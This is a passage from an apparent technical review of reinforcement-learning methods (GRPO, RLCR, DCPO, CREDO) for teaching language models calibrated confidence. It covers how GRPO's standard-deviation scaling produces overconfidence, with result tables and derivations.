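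Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. The "language model" only chose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B forecast whether disturbing a gene with the editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity, with rewards based on real experimental results. The researchers compared GRPO with PPO and with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

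| Algorithm | Artificial questions: ECE / AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 / 0.75 | 0.292 / 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 / 0.82 | 0.036 / 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 / 0.82 | 0.040 / 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 / 0.82 | 0.038 / 0.72 |

On the artificial questions, GRPO pushed the forecast to 99% for every category with a rate above 50% and to 1% for every other category, so a category with a rate of 55% got the same forecast as one with 95%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this, because all four algorithms put the forecast on the correct side of 50% about equally often. Clipping large updates, which both GRPO and PPO do, made no difference.

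### How the division favours bluffing

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. In a group of eight responses, four forecast 70% and four forecast 99%. All eight are scored against the same outcome, so the group contains only two different rewards.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for "70%" | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for "99%" | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
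| Advantage of "99%", no division | +0.17 | −1.70 | −0.39 |
| Advantage of "99%", with division | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.40 |

An overconfident answer usually gains a little reward but sometimes loses a lot. Without division by the standard deviation, the large losses outweigh the small gains, and training discourages overconfidence. But the standard deviation is about ten times as large when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by it shrinks the large loss to the size of the small gain. Only the frequency of gains and losses then matters, and because the overconfident answer gains 70% of the time, training encourages it.

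The same thing happens when forecasts cluster around one value. Near 90%, raising the forecast by one point increases the reward by about 0.011 if the event happens and reduces it by about 0.1 if it doesn't. This nine-to-one ratio should stop a model from going above 90% when the true chance is lower. But the rewards in the group are also nine times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by that spread cancels the ratio. Training then pushes the forecast up whenever the event is more likely than not.

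The bias grows during training. Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO's advantages were close to correct while the forecasts were still spread evenly from 1% to 99%. The advantages became distorted as the forecasts gathered around the true probability, and more distorted as the forecasts moved past it.

A developer who replaces exact match with a reward for honest confidence but keeps the usual version of GRPO may lose some or all of the benefit. This doesn't show that exact-match training itself makes models overconfident, because the reward in these experiments scored a probability. An exact-match verifier ignores any confidence stated outside the answer, so it has no penalty for confident errors that the division could shrink.

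With RLCR, the risk of overconfidence should depend on whether the responses in a group agree. If some are right and some wrong, all their rewards are divided by the same standard deviation, so a confident error is still penalized much more than a cautious one. If all the responses give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, like forecasts of a single event, and the bias can return. Training against a verifier tends to make such agreement more common.

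Damani and colleagues left out the division when they trained with RLCR, and suggested that this might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. They were following *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewarded forecasts of real events with the Brier score.

*AlphaBet* (2026) confirms the effect on forecasts of real events. It trained GLM-4.5-Air with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score as the reward, each with and without the division, and tested every saved checkpoint. Under both rewards, the division made the forecasts progressively worse by both scores, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than to the model's ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. The forecasts were too close to 0% or 100%.

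Random outcomes don't have to make a model overconfident. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on real events with proper scoring rules. The model's calibration error halved and its Brier score improved by 27%.

### A bias from the group average

Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless when each response's reward depends on that response alone. It causes trouble when the reward also depends on the other responses, as it does when developers reward variety. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that GRPO then trains the model to produce responses that beat the others in their group. If two responses are equally good but different, both earn the same variety bonus, so each one's reward equals the average and neither gets credit for being different.

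This matters for honesty if a developer wants the frequency of a model's answers to reflect their chances of being right. In the earlier example, the model gave A, B and C chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose a reward is designed to make its samples follow those proportions. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, GRPO with two samples per question would eventually train the model to answer A every time. With eight samples, the model would end up answering A, B and C about 72%, 26% and 2% of the time.

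In a test of the two-sample case, Qwen3.5-9B was trained to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions. Under GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each response with what it adds to the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08. None of these runs divided by the standard deviation, so this bias is separate from the one that division causes.

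### Noisy outcomes and damaged reasoning

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during an American football game. Rewarding each forecast with its Brier score against the final result made calibration worse.

Singh and colleagues give two causes of overconfidence. The first is noise, because a team with a 70% chance of winning either wins or loses, and the reward pulls the model towards whichever happened. The second is that training changed the reasoning as well as the forecast. The reward depends only on the final probability, but the update also applies to every token before it, and the model's written arguments became incoherent.

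Noise alone can't explain a lasting bias, because an honest forecast still has the best Brier score on average. Bereket and Leskovec's PPO and RLOO models also learned from single random outcomes and were well calibrated. Noise can slow learning, though, and it causes lasting harm when an algorithm treats lucky and unlucky outcomes differently, as GRPO does through its division step.

To remove the noise, Singh and colleagues replaced each game's result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations. If that share is 70%, a forecast of 70% always gets the highest reward, so rescaling the rewards can't make an overconfident forecast the better choice. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model give its forecast directly or used a gradient mask, which blocks updates to the reasoning tokens.

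With direct forecasts, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model not trained for the task. Ordinary training had disrupted the model's ability to reason in a way that supported its forecast, and the mask's benefit was to prevent this. But the trained model's Brier score was no better than that of the leading model or of a simple table of past results. The method also needs many similar past cases, which are available for football but not for most questions.

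### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective itself. They argue that in an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy and the change that most improves calibration point in opposing directions. If so, combining accuracy and calibration in one reward, as RLCR does, would sacrifice some accuracy.

Their proof considers one question. Let a be the model's chance of answering it correctly and c its average confidence over all the responses it might give. The proof assumes that c is higher than a, and that right responses tend to come with more confidence than wrong ones. Lowering average confidence means making confident responses rarer. Because those are more often right, accuracy falls too. Formally, a suitably scaled product of the two gradients is

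−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

where ℓ is the calibration loss, R is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and φ is a response's confidence. Under the assumptions, both factors are positive, so the product is negative and the gradients conflict.

However, the calibration loss compares c with a, and training changes both. The proof takes the derivative with respect to c but leaves out the effect of changes in a, which amounts to holding accuracy fixed. The omission changes the conclusion. Take the squared gap (c − a)² as the loss, and let D be the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. With the missing term restored, the product becomes

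2(c − a) × a(1 − a) × (1 − D)

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so D can't exceed 1 and the product can't be negative. For this loss, the gradients of an overconfident model never conflict.

Suppose a model is right half the time, with an average confidence of 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Its overall average confidence is 90%, which is 40 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 60% without changing those two confidence levels, the overall average rises only to 91% and the gap falls to 31 points. Calibration has improved because accuracy has, as happened in many of the experiments with plain GRPO.

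Even when the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict at some point in training, the model may still be able to achieve both. It can keep its answer and report lower confidence in it, and RLCR rewards an overconfident model for doing so.

A combined reward can still add noise to what the model learns about solving problems. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right, but seven state 90% confidence and one states 30%. Under RLCR, the seven earn 0.99 each and the last earns 0.51, which is 0.42 below the group's average. GRPO would lower the probability of every token in that last response, including its correct reasoning, because its stated confidence was too low. This noise may average out over many groups.

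### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, avoids this by splitting each response into two parts. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the usual exact-match reward. The confidence tokens receive a penalty equal to the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if not) and the fraction of correct responses in the group. If four of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.75 for the correct ones and 0.25 for the others.

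*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out that the two rewards still act on one set of parameters. Training the confidence tokens can therefore change the reasoning indirectly.

Ma and colleagues prove that honest confidence is optimal under a strictly proper scoring rule, but DCPO's confidence reward isn't one, because it penalizes the absolute distance between the model's reported confidence and a target. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. Ignoring chance variation in the group, its target is 0.85 when it is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. The average distance is 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.15 if it reports 85%, so the reward favours overconfidence. Squaring the distance would make 70% the best report.

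DCPO nevertheless did well when used to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with results averaged over five benchmarks. The expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated from the model's stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, confidence requested in the test | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO, confidence not requested | 60.4% | – |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
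| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The headline fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 compares DCPO with the untrained model. DCPO's ECE is only 0.011 lower than RLCR's, so its main advantage over RLCR is accuracy, which is 4.3 percentage points higher and matches GRPO's.

When Ma and colleagues applied DCPO's confidence target without separating the rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This result supports separating the rewards. But RLCR also combines its rewards and had a much lower ECE, so combining rewards can't be the only cause of poor calibration.

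### The disputed accuracy cost of RLCR

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR caused almost no loss of accuracy, but Ma and colleagues found a loss of about four points. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* later trained models with both methods on the same mathematics data as Ma and colleagues. The table compares accuracy in the three studies, which each used their own set of tests.

| Study and model | Exact match | RLCR | DCPO |
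|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0% | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 66.3% | 65.1% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |

The gap Ma and colleagues found between GRPO and RLCR depends partly on whether the prompt asks the GRPO model for a confidence. When it did, the GRPO model scored three points lower, and RLCR was only 0.9 points behind. But they had trained the RLCR model to give a confidence, so comparing it with the GRPO model's score without that request is also reasonable.

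About three quarters of the four-point gap came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 30 problems each. On the 2024 test, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 42.5%, a difference of about three problems. On MATH-500, they scored almost the same, at 90.2% and 90.4%. Chance could explain some of the gap, but RLCR also had lower average accuracy than GRPO with both Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The experiments differ in several other ways. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question, and Ma and colleagues sampled eight. Damani and colleagues started from a pretrained model, while Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training. Damani and colleagues also kept only problems with numerical answers, to reduce verifier errors, and tested on easier problems.

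The difficulty of the problems could matter because RLCR rewards improvement less on the hardest ones. An honest model earns p² on average, where p is its chance of being right. Raising p from 10% to 20% therefore adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under exact match, either increase adds 0.10. But this can't be the full explanation either, since the weakest model in the table, Qwen3-1.7B, did better with RLCR than with exact match.

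Dividing by the standard deviation may also cause the loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues removed this step, while both other papers define GRPO with it. But RLCR didn't reduce the accuracy of the two smaller models in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, so the division doesn't always cause a loss. To find out whether it contributes, researchers would have to train the same model on the same problems with and without the division, several times each.

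DCPO kept its accuracy in the later study but not its calibration. On Qwen3-8B, DCPO's ECE was 0.217, worse than plain GRPO's 0.199 and RLCR's 0.159. The later study allowed much longer responses and asked the model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a confidence number. Each team was also comparing its own method with other researchers' methods, and may have tuned its own more carefully.

### Reading confidence without sampling it

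Because stated confidence bunches together, users have few thresholds to choose from when deciding which answers to accept. On programming tasks, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* counted 12 possible thresholds for RLCR and 10 for DCPO. Half of DCPO's answers shared its highest confidence value, so a user couldn't use stated confidence to pick out the more reliable answers in that half.

This also limits how cautious a model can be. He et al. trained a 30-billion-parameter model with RLCR and with their own method, which trains for a chosen confidence target. The two resulting models made similar numbers of errors when they answered the same share of questions. But the RLCR model couldn't be made to answer as few questions as the other, and a user might want fewer answers where errors have serious consequences.

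*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* attributes the problem to expressing confidence in sampled text. If a model should report 70% but writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its average is right, but the variation worsens its Brier score by 0.01 on average. Training therefore favours writing the same number every time in a given situation. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't explain why different situations end up with the same number. The untrained model's numbers were also already bunched together.

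Sampling also makes learning less direct. When the model writes "0.9" and is wrong, the low reward doesn't indicate how a slightly lower number would have scored.

The paper's alternative, CREDO, reserves two special tokens that stand for high and low confidence. At a fixed place in the response, it reads the probabilities of both and computes

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

This value can be any number between 0 and 1, and it is differentiable. It changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can calculate exactly how to adjust them to move it towards a target. CREDO uses the same target as DCPO but penalizes the squared distance from it.

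The target still biases the readout slightly. If a response has a 90% chance of being right on a problem that the model solves half the time, the best readout with groups of eight is about 73%. The readout is right on average over all responses to a problem but understates the differences between them.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, averaged over seven tests and three training runs.

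| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.204 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.171 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 0.198 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 0.086 |

CREDO's lead was smaller on programming, where its ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.075 for RLCR. CREDO was also more accurate (60.0% against 55.3%). When the researchers tested the mathematics model on programming, CREDO's ECE rose to 0.138, which was still the lowest of the four.

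### Learning more from surprises

Some of CREDO's accuracy gain comes from using the model's confidence to guide training. The method gives more weight to responses with surprising results, such as confident errors or unexpected successes. In a single run, removing this weighting lowered accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 72.1%.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, weight training updates by surprise without rewarding calibration. Before scoring a response, they have the same model predict whether it will succeed. If the prediction is wrong, the response counts for more in the update, twice as much by default.

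They measured how often responses failed when the model had predicted success. On science questions, this rate was 34.2% at the end of training with their base method and between 20.9% and 24.9% with the extra weighting. On tasks that required tools, it was 40.7% with the base method and between 33.6% and 38.2% with the weighting. Giving extra weight to random responses also lowered the rate on those tasks, to 36.3%, so it isn't clear that surprise caused the improvement there.

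The base method had already cut the rate from about 75% on science questions, and higher accuracy tends to lower it. The predictions can also only be success, failure or unsure, so this training doesn't teach a model to distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance.

### The information left after exact-match training

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* also shows that a model trained only for correctness can retain more information about its errors than its stated confidence reflects. When such a model writes a confidence score like 0.9, it gives some probability to every other digit too. The researchers replaced the written score with an average of the possible values, weighted by these probabilities. This raised the GRPO model's AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 with no further training. ECE fell only from 0.199 to 0.192, so the model was still overconfident.

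Another test used a separate component, trained to predict from a GRPO model's internal state whether its answer was right. The answers still earned only the ordinary accuracy reward. The component reached an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, close to CREDO's 0.094 and 0.933 in the same single-run comparison. CREDO had a larger advantage in accuracy, at 75.3% against 70.2%.

A GRPO model's internal state apparently contains much better evidence about which answers are wrong than its output token probabilities do, even after training with a reward that gives no credit for it. Ma and colleagues concluded that correcting the model's confidence after training doesn't work, because their own predictor reached an AUROC of only 0.575, but that predictor used only the output token probabilities.
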